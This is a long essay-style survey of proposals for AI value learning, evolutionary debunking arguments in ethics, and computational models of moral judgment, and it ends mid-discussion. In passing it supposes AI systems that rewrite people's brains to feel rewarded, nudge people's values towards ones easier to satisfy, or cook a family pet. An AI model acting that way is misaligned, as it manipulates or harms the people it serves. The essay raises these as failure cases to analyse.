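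A value learner would first map one person's sources of reward, from food to moral emotions, and then their concepts and the feelings attached to them. It could then rank outcomes, and for an unfamiliar one it would estimate how rewarding the person would find living with it. It would also have to judge its own actions by the person's present values, which should stop it from rewriting their brain to make them feel rewarded all the time. Sotala doesn't specify what data would reveal the feelings, which is a large gap.

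Unlike Dearnaley's definition, Sotala's includes values that people learn from their culture. But he concentrates on what people like and largely sets aside what they crave without liking. He also concedes that his account doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher aims, and that it makes no new predictions yet. When a person's values conflict, the order in which they think about the dilemmas could determine the result. Sotala suggests that the AI might then nudge them towards the values that are easiest to satisfy, if their current values allow it. This condition protects them only weakly, because each nudge changes the values by which they would judge the next one.

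### Mammalian emotions as a starting point

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, give the example of a domestic robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it, because it has missed what the pet means to the family. They assume that an AI will learn values by observing behaviour, and ask what it should believe before it starts. In Bayesian terms,

P(values | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | values) × P(values),

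and their proposal concerns the last term, the prior. A robot that already expected people to form attachments would need to see much less before it concluded that the cat wasn't food.

Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The AI would learn the rest from human behaviour, and perhaps from literature and film. As a test, they suggest inferring goals separately from videos of humans and of other mammals, then comparing the results. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), restates the approach, with the hope that it will shorten the time needed to reach strong guarantees of alignment.

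Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food for the spice and the other wants Italian for the noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both. But this only works when some option satisfies everyone. Two people can both value family and honesty and still disagree about whether a son should report his father for theft.

None of the seven systems in the prior deals directly with fairness, reciprocity or property, although people in many societies approve of all three. Sarma and Hay also sometimes propose that the AI should assume that humans have mammalian emotions, and sometimes that designers should give the AI itself "a core mammalian goal structure". The second proposal is much riskier, since a value learner needs to know that people feel rage but doesn't need to feel it.

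### Byrnes on social instincts

The shard theorists' objection makes it hard to see how genes could make anyone care about other people's feelings. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, tries to explain how they could. He divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, which includes the cortex, and a part that the genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies rewards and has no concept of friendship, but it can react to crude cues such as a face or a voice.

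Learning then extends the reaction to merely thinking about someone. Byrnes proposes that at such moments the brain briefly stops attending to its own body's feelings. Any feeling that the cortex represents just then probably belongs to the other person, and the innate part can respond to it. In simplified form, the resulting reward is

R ≈ a × s × p,

where a is how important the encounter feels, s is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems. If a friend is in pain, s is positive and p is negative, so R is negative and the sight is unpleasant. If an enemy is in pain, both are negative and R is positive, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes thinks that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. People react most strongly to someone's feelings when that person turns to look at them, and at that moment the person is usually thinking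 about them.

Byrnes is confident about the division of the brain and the innate cues, but calls the specific circuits speculative. He posted a third version of the preprint in May 2026. In a follow-up, *Social drives 1* (2025), he relates the circuit to everyday behaviour. A comment on that post objects that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing his side. Byrnes could answer that the brain briefly treats the soldier as a friend, but he would need an independent way to tell when this happens.

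In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes considers building edited versions of these instincts into an AI, probably without schadenfreude or the lust for power. The AI would form its own values from these drives and its experience. Its designers would rely on knowing how those values arose rather than specifying what they should be, so the approach has no value target in the usual sense. It also offers no easy guarantees, because the AI would not grow up with a human body in a human community, and researchers might understand only a fraction of the circuitry. Byrnes adds that a loving upbringing cannot replace the instincts, as people who raised wolves or chimpanzees at home have found.

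### Loyalty to one's group

Suppose a woman asks an AI how to divide a donation between flood victims in her home town and worse-off ones abroad. Under Dearnaley's definition, group loyalty and fairness are both plausible adaptations, and the partial ordering may not rank one division above another. But he also argues that in a world of eight billion people "tribe" should mean roughly the whole species, and that thinking in small groups has been maladaptive for thousands of years. An AI that accepted this would favour the victims abroad, basing its advice on the correction for mismatch rather than on evolved loyalty.

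Sotala's value learner would study the woman. She may have years of good feeling attached to both her home town and her idea of fairness. The AI would predict how she would decide after thinking about each group in turn, and the answer could depend on which group she considered first. An AI with Sarma and Hay's prior would expect her to care about people she is attached to. That expectation fits her neighbours better than a whole town of mostly strangers, so the AI would need to study her past behaviour. It would learn from a record of local donations that she is loyal to her town, but not whether she thinks she should be.

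In Byrnes's model, her sympathy depends on whom she is thinking about and how important they feel, so a photograph of one family abroad could change her answer. An AI with similar instincts might waver in the same way. Byrnes also points out that sympathy can lead people to ignore someone's suffering, because that too ends their discomfort. Removing spite from the AI would not solve this problem.

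### Tribalism and dominance

A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that human values include ambition, hierarchy and dominance. They called universal concern "a late and strange development" and expected evolutionary psychology to push an AI towards tribalism. Dearnaley replied that tribalism made sense on the savannah but not among nuclear-armed alliances. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other now.

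The objection is sound. Defeating a rival group can increase the winners' reproductive success, so evolutionary theory doesn't show that tribalism is always a mistake, even though the danger of nuclear war is an excellent reason to reject it. Dearnaley can reply that evolved compromises restrain selfish desires, as they do with the bank vaults, but those compromises mainly govern behaviour within a group. Byrnes's plan to edit the instincts deals with the problem more directly. He thinks the circuits behind spite and compassion are separable, but warns that other good and bad drives may not be. In either case, the designers have to decide which drives are bad by some standard other than evolution.

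### Differences between people

People also differ, partly for genetic reasons. Dearnaley limits his definition to what the great majority share, and says he hasn't specified what to do if 2 to 4 percent of people have different genes for part of it. The commenter replied that a shared genome still produces different blood types, and that political disagreements look closer to an even split.

If so, the shared part may settle little beyond basic questions such as whether humanity should survive. That is useful, but an AI giving advice on a divisive question would need some other basis for it. Even a shared instinct can lead to different values. Byrnes suggests that someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely notices people in the background will come to care more about being admired than about others' welfare. Sotala's approach accommodates such differences better because it models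 each person separately, but it then requires combining their values, and he mostly leaves aside how to do that.

### What people feel and what an AI should do

Hume's point that facts alone never entail an "ought" also applies to evolved dispositions. Dearnaley tries to avoid the problem by making no moral claims. When he writes "should", he usually means that humans tend to think so, or he is giving conditional advice, such as what to avoid if you don't want everyone to die. One commenter accused him of hiding a moral position to avoid criticism.

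Critics often describe any step from nature to morality as the naturalistic fallacy. *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (2006) points out that there are many versions of this supposed fallacy, and that people often use the name as if someone had proved that nature and value are entirely separate. Calling an argument by that name therefore doesn't refute it. But Dearnaley still needs a reason for an AI to act on the dispositions that people share. He argues that an AI is a tool and that tools should serve their users, in this case all of humanity. Many people would accept that, but it is a moral premise about whose interests count. Someone who thinks that wild animals matter as much as people would reject it, and no discovery about human evolution would prove them wrong.

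### How much extrapolation remains

Another commenter said that the proposal seems continuous with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, because it uses evolutionary psychology to identify human values and then has to extrapolate them to situations our ancestors never faced. Dearnaley conceded that calling his proposal an "alternative" in the title was a rhetorical oversimplification, and that it needs a scaled-down version of coherent extrapolated volition. He still thinks that evolutionary psychology gives a value learner a firmer starting point. He also regards the willingness to revise our values as an adaptation, so an AI that helps people to reflect is respecting an evolved value.

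How much difference this makes depends on how often evolved values misfire. Dearnaley expects people to face unfamiliar situations more often once they have access to AI, so reflection, which he meant for special cases, may decide many of the important ones. His other safeguard is to extrapolate only a certain distance, but he gives no way to measure that distance. Two AI systems could agree on everything about human evolution but stop extrapolating at different points, and so give the woman with the donation different advice.

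## Arguments for discounting evolved intuitions

An AI that helps people revise their evolved intuitions needs some way to decide which ones deserve less trust. Dearnaley would revise those that have become harmful. Several philosophers instead propose judging an intuition by its origin. A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses support because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives these arguments a common form. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't lead people towards the truth. If both premises are true, the person has no good reason to keep the belief, just as they would have none if they had settled the question by flipping a coin.

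Kahane points out two limits of these arguments. First, they can remove the grounds for a belief but can't show that it is false, since even an unreliable process, such as a coin toss, sometimes gives the right answer. Second, they work only if a process that doesn't track the truth explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for good reasons. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but this doesn't cast doubt on relativity. Intuitions are more vulnerable than theories because people often have no further reasons to offer for them.

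### Singer and Greene against the footbridge intuition

The philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use a debunking argument to defend consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately matter. Utilitarianism is its best-known form. They argue against deontology, the view that rights and duties sometimes forbid the act with the best consequences. Refusing to push the stranger off the footbridge is a typical deontological judgment, and flipping the switch is a typical consequentialist one.

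Singer (2005) argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* that for most of our evolutionary history, people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and that humans therefore evolved a quick emotional aversion to this kind of violence. In trolley cases, the thought of pushing a stranger triggers this aversion, but flipping a switch doesn't, because nobody could kill that way until a century or two ago. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. He concludes that the two cases don't differ morally and that one should push the stranger as well as flip the switch.

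Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, breaks the argument into steps:

1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is "personal", meaning up close.
2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no force.

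Singer needs to exempt the intuition that five deaths are worse than one, or his conclusion would lose its support. He suggests that this intuition is rational rather than evolved, because natural selection gave people little concern for humanity as a whole.

Greene's second argument is that deontologists rationalise. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene imagines a friend, Alice, who says she likes certain dates for their wit or kindness. Her records show that she has liked every date over six foot four and none who were shorter. We can conclude from this pattern that she is rationalising, without having to examine each of her reasons. Greene thinks that deontologists do something similar when they construct elaborate theories of rights whose verdicts match their emotional reactions.

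Some of his evidence comes from outside the trolley cases. In an experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, ten people each received $10, and some then lost it by drawing a card. Each person who kept the money could give part of it to one of the losers, identified only by a number. Those who drew the number before deciding how much to give gave 60 percent more on average than those who drew it afterwards, although neither group would ever learn who the recipient was. The experiment is a better example of a morally irrelevant influence than the footbridge case, because many people defend the distinction in that case, but few would defend giving more to "person 4" than to "the person whose number I am about to draw".

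### The evidence for two processes

Greene proposes a dual-process explanation in which fast, automatic emotional processes usually drive deontological judgments, while slower, more flexible reasoning drives consequentialist ones. When the two conflict, they compete to determine the person's verdict.

To test this, Greene and colleagues scanned the brains of people judging about 60 dilemmas, roughly a third personal, a third impersonal and a third non-moral. A dilemma counted as personal if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely redirect an existing threat. The first report, in 2001, described two experiments with nine people each, and a second, in 2004, added 32 people. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that neuroscientists associate with emotion, such as the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex. Impersonal dilemmas produced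 more activity in regions associated with reasoning and working memory.

The 2004 report also compared answers to hard personal dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the baby's parent can keep it quiet only by smothering it. People who approved of smothering the baby showed more activity in the reasoning regions than people who did not. But activity in the posterior cingulate, a region linked to emotion, also predicted consequentialist answers. Greene replies that consequentialist judgments involve a different kind of emotion, which is weighed like a currency rather than acting like an alarm. Berker finds no evidence for this distinction apart from Greene's introspection.

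The theory also predicts that people need extra time to approve of a personal harm, because they have to overcome an emotional response. In the 2001 data, approval took 6.8 seconds on average and disapproval 5.0. But the personal dilemmas included cases such as an architect wondering whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building. Nearly everyone quickly rejected these, which lowered the average time for disapproval. When Greene's team left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. According to Berker, another group's reanalysis showed that the 2001 data contradict the prediction.

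In a later experiment, Greene and colleagues had people judge dilemmas while doing a second, mentally demanding task. The extra task slowed consequentialist but not deontological answers to hard personal dilemmas, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the task should make consequentialist answers less common, but it did not. Greene's team suggested that participants had persisted despite the interference, but this assumes that participants knew in advance which answer they were trying to reach.

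Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region important for emotion. The patients gave consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas more often than other people. Critics noted that the patients also had damage in a region that Greene links to reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate emotion. Berker adds that many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives, which makes them poor models for anyone who wants to rely less on emotion.

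Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the order of the two processes more directly in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). Participants answered first under time pressure while remembering a visual pattern, then again with time to think. Most of those who gave the consequentialist answer the second time had already given it the first time. This is a serious problem for Singer, who thinks people reach the consequentialist answer to the footbridge case by using reasoning to overcome an initial emotional response. If many people reach that answer just as quickly, speed doesn't distinguish the judgments he trusts from those he wants to discard.

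Together, the experiments suggest that emotion contributes to the aversion to pushing. The evidence that consequentialist judgments come from a separate, slower process is much weaker.

### What the brain scans contribute

Berker argues that even if the dual-process theory were true, it would not support Singer's conclusion. Many philosophers regard emotions as a way of noticing what matters morally, which counts against dismissing them as unreliable. To show that emotional responses are mental shortcuts that often go wrong, we would need to check them against the right answers, as we can in arithmetic, but people disagree about what the right answers in ethics are. An appeal to evolution alone doesn't favour either side, because our capacity for consequentialist reasoning evolved too.

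The remaining argument is that deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant, and Berker doubts its first step. Suppose a trolley is heading towards five people on a turntable. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable, but it will then crush a bystander. This harm is personal by Greene's definition, yet the philosopher Frances Kamm finds pushing permissible. Greene has since accepted that the definition fails. Separately, five moral philosophers classified 41 of the moral dilemmas from the 2001 experiments, and a majority saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 15 of them.

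Nobody can say whether the trigger for deontological intuitions is morally irrelevant without a correct account of what that trigger is. Almost everyone would agree that physical distance doesn't matter in itself, but far fewer would say the same of the difference between starting a new threat and redirecting an existing one. Deontologists can make the same kind of complaint about consequentialist intuitions, for example that they ignore the separateness of persons by treating one person's loss as if gains to others could cancel it.

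Berker's main objection is that the brain scans play no part in the argument. The second step is a moral claim that requires moral reasoning to defend, as Singer and Greene accept. Removing the word "emotional" from the other steps leaves the argument exactly as strong. Berker allows neuroscience an indirect role. If a brain region usually involved in distinguishing intended from unintended acts becomes active during certain moral judgments, researchers have a clue about which feature of an act those judgments respond to. They must still decide whether that feature matters morally.

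I find no good answer to this in Greene's or Singer's papers, and it has a practical consequence for value learning.

 Even an AI with a brain scan of everyone it served would still need to know which features of a case should count.

### Street's dilemma

Singer wants to discount only some intuitions. Street (2006) makes a much more general argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against moral realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of everyone's evaluative attitudes, including those they would have after reflection.

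Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People almost everywhere think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay help. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants. Street thinks that selection shaped simpler tendencies, like a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that groomed it, and that these tendencies in turn shaped our judgments. She doesn't claim that genes encode the judgments themselves. If humans had evolved like lions, males might feel called upon to kill other males' offspring, and our considered morality would probably look very different. She says that the evolutionary details are speculative and that her argument depends on their being roughly right.

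A realist then has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our judgments could match those truths only by an extraordinary coincidence, so most of them are probably wrong.

A realist might answer that reflection can correct the distortions selection introduced into our evaluative judgments. Street replies that people can assess an evaluative judgment only by relying on other evaluative judgments. If selection distorted all the judgments they start with, reflection uses some distorted judgments to correct others, and there is no reason to expect the result to be closer to the truth.

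According to the "tracking account", selection led people towards the truth because those who recognised what they had reason to do survived more often. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with her "adaptive link account", which holds that evaluative tendencies spread because they made our ancestors respond to their circumstances in useful ways, whether or not the resulting judgments were true. For example, parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore had more surviving children.

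Sharon Street thinks the adaptive link account is better than the tracking account in three ways. It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is clearer, because it's obvious why noticing a predator helps an animal survive but not why noticing an independent moral truth would. It also explains more, including our tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of our own group. A realist who rejects that tendency can hardly say that it evolved because it is correct.

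Some realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which our ancestors could have detected just as they detected fires. Street answers that we would still have to use our evolved judgments to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. Others suggest that our capacity for moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability, like our capacity for astrophysics. She replies that a specialised ability to grasp moral truths is unlikely to have arisen by accident, and that if it grew out of a simpler ability to recognise them, the realist must explain how the simpler ability evolved. This reply is less convincing than the rest of her argument, because people may not need a specialised ability if general reasoning can reveal moral truths, though a realist would still have to explain where its moral premises come from.

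Street concludes that realism is false, not that our values are mistaken. Anti-realists think truths about value depend on what people value, so they would expect the two to overlap. But for realists, the dilemma threatens every evaluative belief, because natural selection explains why people think suffering is bad at least as well as it explains their reluctance to push a stranger off a bridge.

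### Why selective debunking tends to spread

*Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Rowland 2019) calls arguments like Singer's "local" and arguments against all ethical beliefs "global". Several philosophers doubt that a local argument can avoid becoming global. Kahane argues that anyone who uses one has to assume that there are objective moral truths, since otherwise there would be nothing for evolution to fail to track. But the claim that evolution does not track moral truth then applies to every evolved intuition, including those the debunker wants to keep.

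Philosophers have discounted evolved intuitions in incompatible ways. Roger Crisp suggests an evolutionary explanation of why people value accomplishment apart from pleasure, and has most confidence in the rationality of self-interest. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter cast doubt on self-interest by pointing out that selection favours selfish animals. Each argument seems plausible alone, but someone who accepted all of them would have few values left.

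Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later defended a more careful version, claiming that evolution undermines our partiality towards ourselves and our families but not the principle of universal benevolence, because selection would not have favoured a concern for everyone alike. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, replies that benevolence is of little use without a belief about what is good for people. If evolution undermines partiality, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad, and any defence of that belief is also available to defenders of partiality. Debunking arguments therefore threaten utilitarianism as much as they threaten its rivals.

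Katia Vavova questions whether the global argument gives us evidence of error. We would need some idea of what the moral truth is to know that evolution led us away from it. If the debunker asks us to set aside all our moral beliefs, we can't tell whether it did. If we may keep some, such as that pain is bad and that children's lives matter, then evolution seems to have led us fairly close to the truth. Either way, we have no good reason to think that we are mostly wrong. Similarly, we can't prove that our senses are reliable without relying on them, but few people conclude that they should stop trusting their senses.

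Street could answer that this defends the suspect beliefs by relying on them. That objection is fair if the aim is to prove that our moral beliefs are reliable, but Vavova only needs to show that the absence of a proof is not evidence of error, and she seems right. Her argument also suggests how selective debunking could work. Someone confident that outsiders matter as much as neighbours can use the evolutionary explanation of group loyalty to understand a bias she already has moral grounds to reject. The explanation adds to her case but can't replace those grounds.

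### Reflective equilibrium and unfamiliar cases

Singer also uses the evolutionary story against reflective equilibrium. He sees little point in designing a moral theory to fit judgments that come from our ancestors' circumstances. A defender can reply that wide reflective equilibrium already takes such explanations into account. Singer accepts this, but says that a method flexible enough to reject all our ordinary moral beliefs is nearly empty. Folke Tersman's paper *Fresh Air?* divides the problem better. It argues that if the evidence undermines only some intuitions, reflective equilibrium can drop them and remain a distinctive method. If the evidence undermines all of them, it leads to a general scepticism that threatens every method of moral argument, including Singer's.

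The dual-process theory also suggests a difficulty with unfamiliar cases. Fast judgments tend to be reliable when a person has experienced many similar situations and learned from the results, but few people have any experience with cases like pushing a stranger in front of a trolley to stop it. Fast judgments about such cases are therefore an unreliable starting point for reflective equilibrium. Restricting it to judgments about familiar cases would avoid this problem, but the resulting principles might not apply to unfamiliar ones, where people most need guidance.

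The argument from unfamiliarity differs from Singer's and partly conflicts with it. Singer's reason for discounting the reaction to the footbridge case is that pushing is an ancient kind of violence, whereas here the reason is that the case is so strange. The two reasons are compatible if the aversion to pushing people off high places evolved where doing so almost never saved anyone. But unfamiliarity also counts against the quick judgment that one should flip the switch, so it gives no special support to consequentialism.

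The difficulty is real but not decisive. Familiarity comes in degrees, and an unfamiliar case usually has some familiar parts. A person considering a policy that affects millions of strangers knows what it is like to be ill or cheated, even if she can't picture that many people. Considered judgments may also come from slow reasoning, which the argument doesn't cover. A value learner could reasonably give less weight to quick answers about unfamiliar cases and check whether a principle drawn from familiar ones gives sensible results in other cases, though it would still have to rely on someone's judgment about what is sensible.

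### A rule for weighting judgments

A value learner can treat these disputes as disagreements about how much evidence a judgment provides. Suppose a person judges that an act is wrong. The weight of that judgment is the ratio

P(she judges it wrong | it is wrong) / P(she judges it wrong | it is not wrong).

When a person condemns an act, the learner multiplies its previous odds that the act is wrong by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that she would condemn the act if it is wrong, divided by the probability that she would condemn it if it isn't. If both probabilities are 0.8, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, so her judgment is no evidence of whether the act is wrong. If they are 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2. A learner that began with even odds would then put the probability that the act is wrong at two thirds, and one that began at 20 percent would move to about 33 percent.

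In these terms, Singer claims that the ratio for the footbridge reaction is close to 1, because people recoil from pushing whether or not it is wrong. Such a ratio would not show that pushing is right, which fits Kahane's point that debunking removes support for a belief without refuting it. To conclude that one should push, the learner would also need a ratio above 1 for the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Vavova argues that being unable to estimate a ratio is different from knowing that it equals 1.

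The rule also shows why widespread agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. Ten independent judgments, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten come from the same inherited aversion, they may together count for little more than one. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that when evolution explains an attitude, people would share it even if it were unjustified, so their agreement doesn't justify it. The common ranking of the trolley cases in 42 countries may therefore be strong evidence about human psychology but much weaker evidence about what is right.

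The two probabilities are hard to find. One can test a thermometer by comparing it with a better one, but to test moral judgments this way, the learner would need a list of acts known to be wrong. A consequentialist's list would give the footbridge reaction a low weight and a deontologist's a high one, so the choice of list would settle the dispute in advance. Inconsistency helps a little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* notes that when people answer the same question differently because of its wording, at least one answer must be mistaken, but this doesn't reveal which one.

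A realist believes that a correct list exists but can consult it only through the judgments being tested. An anti-realist can offer a standard that is easier to apply. On the view Street uses as her example, a person's judgment about her reasons is mistaken if she would not hold it in reflective equilibrium. "Wrong" in the formula then means "wrong by the standards she would accept after reflection", and the learner can start to estimate the ratio from data. Suppose she has thought carefully about 20 acts and now condemns ten and accepts ten. She initially condemned eight of the acts she now condemns and four of those she now accepts. The estimated probability that she initially condemns an act is therefore 0.8 if it is wrong and 0.4 if it is not, which gives a ratio of 2.

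A drawback of this standard is that her hostility to outsiders doesn't count as an error if it survives reflection. The standard is also circular, because her conclusions may depend on how much weight each of her initial judgments received during reflection, and the learner was meant to calculate those weights.

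## Computational models of moral judgment

Weighting people's judgments only helps a value learner with cases that people have already judged. The learner has to predict how they would judge every other case. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues argue that many theories of moral decision-making are too vague for this. They predict, for instance, that people will choose an option more often in one kind of situation than in another. A program needs an algorithm that takes a description of a case and returns a specific judgment.

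Psychologists have proposed several models that come closer to human moral judgment. Some of them give the same answer to a familiar case for different reasons, so they give different answers to unfamiliar cases, where the models matter most for value learning.

### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

Cushman (2013) argues that the dual-process theory's contrast between emotion and reasoning is too simple. In trolley problems, people who know that five is more than one won't act on it unless they also care about the five, and an emotional reaction to pushing someone requires some processing to distinguish pushing from flipping a switch. Cushman proposes that both processes combine information with feeling, but that one assigns value to actions, such as hitting someone, and the other to outcomes, such as a broken nose.

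The idea comes from reinforcement learning. A "model-free" learner stores a value Q for each kind of action and updates it after each experience:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward or punishment that followed and α is the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts with no attitude to pushing people (Q = 0), each push ends in tears and a scolding worth −10, and α is 0.2. After three pushes, Q is −4.88. The learner doesn't store the reason that pushing went badly, so the aversion persists even where pushing would do good. A "model-based" learner instead works out what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best expected outcome. On the footbridge the two conflict. In the switch case they don't, because flipping switches has no bad history.

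Some of the best evidence that people assign negative value to actions themselves comes from harmless actions that look harmful. In experiments that Cushman describes, people pretended to shoot someone with a fake gun or hit a plastic baby doll against a table. Doing so constricted their blood vessels, a sign of aversion, more than watching someone else do the same thing or making similar but innocent movements. They knew that nobody would be hurt, so they seem to have been averse to the actions themselves. In other studies, people who said it would upset them to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were also more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five, even when the tests were two years apart. Distress at bad outcomes, such as a football player breaking a leg, predicted these judgments weakly or not at all.

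*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports that people who more firmly rejected harming one innocent person to help several also tended to rely more on model-free learning when they were learning to avoid harming others. The correlation was 0.37 among 36 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.62, so the link could be anywhere from negligible to strong.

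Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third system, which reflexively inhibits actions that seem to lead to something awful. Each system in effect adds weight to an action, and the total weight determines how likely a person is to choose it. This helps explain why people object less to flipping a switch that drops a man through a trapdoor into a trolley's path than to pushing him there, although he dies either way. Pushing people has had worse results in the past than flipping switches, and it brings screams and gore to mind.

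People also judge the trapdoor worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing. Crockett suggests that the reflex interferes with planning, because people shy away from a line of thought once it reaches a death. If each life counts as 1 and the reflex halves the weight of a death and everything that follows from it, diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, because only the death is discounted. With the trapdoor, the five survive because the man dies, so their survival is discounted too, and using it is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. The discount explains why the trapdoor seems worse in this example, but since both values are positive, refusing to use it would require votes against it from the other systems.

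Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people can dislike an action without thinking it is wrong. For example, people who have been burned are reluctant to touch a hot stove, but nobody considers touching one immoral. Ayars also found little evidence for one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments.

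Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, have since provided some evidence, although it doesn't quite fit Cushman's theory. In four experiments, 2,328 participants faced a series of 13 dilemmas between following a moral rule and doing what a cost–benefit calculation favoured, and saw how each choice turned out. For a random half of them, calculation always led to good results, and for the others, rules did. In the first experiment, the share choosing calculation rose from 51.8 to 68.2 percent in the group where it worked and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 percent in the other. Participants changed their expectations about which strategy would succeed. If they had been storing new action values, their emotional reactions to harmful acts should have changed too, but the experiments detected no such change. If 13 made-up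 outcomes can change people's reliance on rules this much, a value learner that questions people only once may partly be measuring their recent experiences.

### Moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgment to grammar. People can judge a trolley case without being able to say why, just as speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. In his model, the mind first parses a description of a case into a tree that shows the agent's act, its effects and which of those effects the agent intends. It then applies rules to the tree and returns a verdict, such as "forbidden" or "permissible".

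In diagrams that Cushman adapts from Mikhail, a death that is a means lies on the path from the act to the rescue, while a death that is a side effect is on a separate branch. The traditional doctrine of double effect treats the two differently. As Ayars explains it, the doctrine allows a harmful side effect only if the harm is unavoidable and the good outweighs it.

In many experiments, people judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end. The loop case from the 42-country survey is a good test of this because the death is a means, but the man only has to flip a switch. Fewer people accepted the sacrifice there than in the switch case, as the grammar predicts, but the drop was only 9 of the 30 percentage points between the switch and footbridge cases. Bodily force probably explains some of the rest. A grammar could include a separate rule against shoving people, but a verdict of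 "forbidden" would still not predict that about half of respondents would disagree.

Crockett similarly objects that the grammar explains how people turn a story into a structure of actions and outcomes, but not how the brain attaches values to the parts and combines them. The two approaches are partly compatible, and Crockett thinks the model-based system does the parsing. Parsing is also hard for a program, because a description of a case may not mention which effects the agent intends.

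### The footbridge in two models

Suppose a woman refuses to push the stranger, and a value learner tries to explain this with each model. The action-value model adds a stored value for pushing, say −6, to the value of the outcome, which is +4 if five people live and one dies. The total is −2, so she refuses. Flipping a switch has a stored value of 0, so the total is +4 and she flips it. The grammar explains her refusal by a rule against killing as a means rather than by a sum. Pushing the stranger breaks this rule because it leads to the stranger's death, which stops the boxcar.

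The explanations make different predictions about other people and cases. If the woman had spent years pushing trainees with parachutes out of aeroplanes, and everyone had been delighted, the action-value model would predict less reluctance, while the grammar would predict the same verdict. In the trapdoor case, the grammar still returns "forbidden", but a bad history of pushing is irrelevant under the action-value model. Cushman can avoid this second difference by supposing that people also attach a learned value to choosing "harm a person" as a step in a plan. Ayars replies that nobody has supported the assumptions this requires.

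The difference also affects what a value learner should predict if the woman reflects on her refusal. If it comes from playground scoldings, she may decide that the scoldings are irrelevant and change her mind, but if it follows from a distinction between means and side effects, she may endorse that distinction once someone states it.

### Universalization

Some acts are harmless when one person does them but disastrous when many do. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people judge such acts by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do them, rather than if everyone did them. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one, and this does no harm because few people want to.

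The model's inputs are the number n of people who would like to do the act and the total utility U(n) if they all did. Its output is the probability that someone finds the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)),

where τ is how strongly consequences affect the judgment and β is a general leaning towards condemning. With τ = 1 and β = 0, a total gain of 1 gives a probability of 73 percent, and a loss of 1 gives 27 percent.

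To test this, the researchers described a lake where 20 vacationers fish and a powerful new hook has become available. If fewer than three people use it, the fish will be fine, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. One vacationer, John, wants to use it. In one version, the other 19 aren't interested, while in the second they would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he would do no harm. Of 608 participants, 76 percent found it acceptable for him to use the hook in the first version and 44 percent in the second, whereas a model based on actual consequences predicts no difference.

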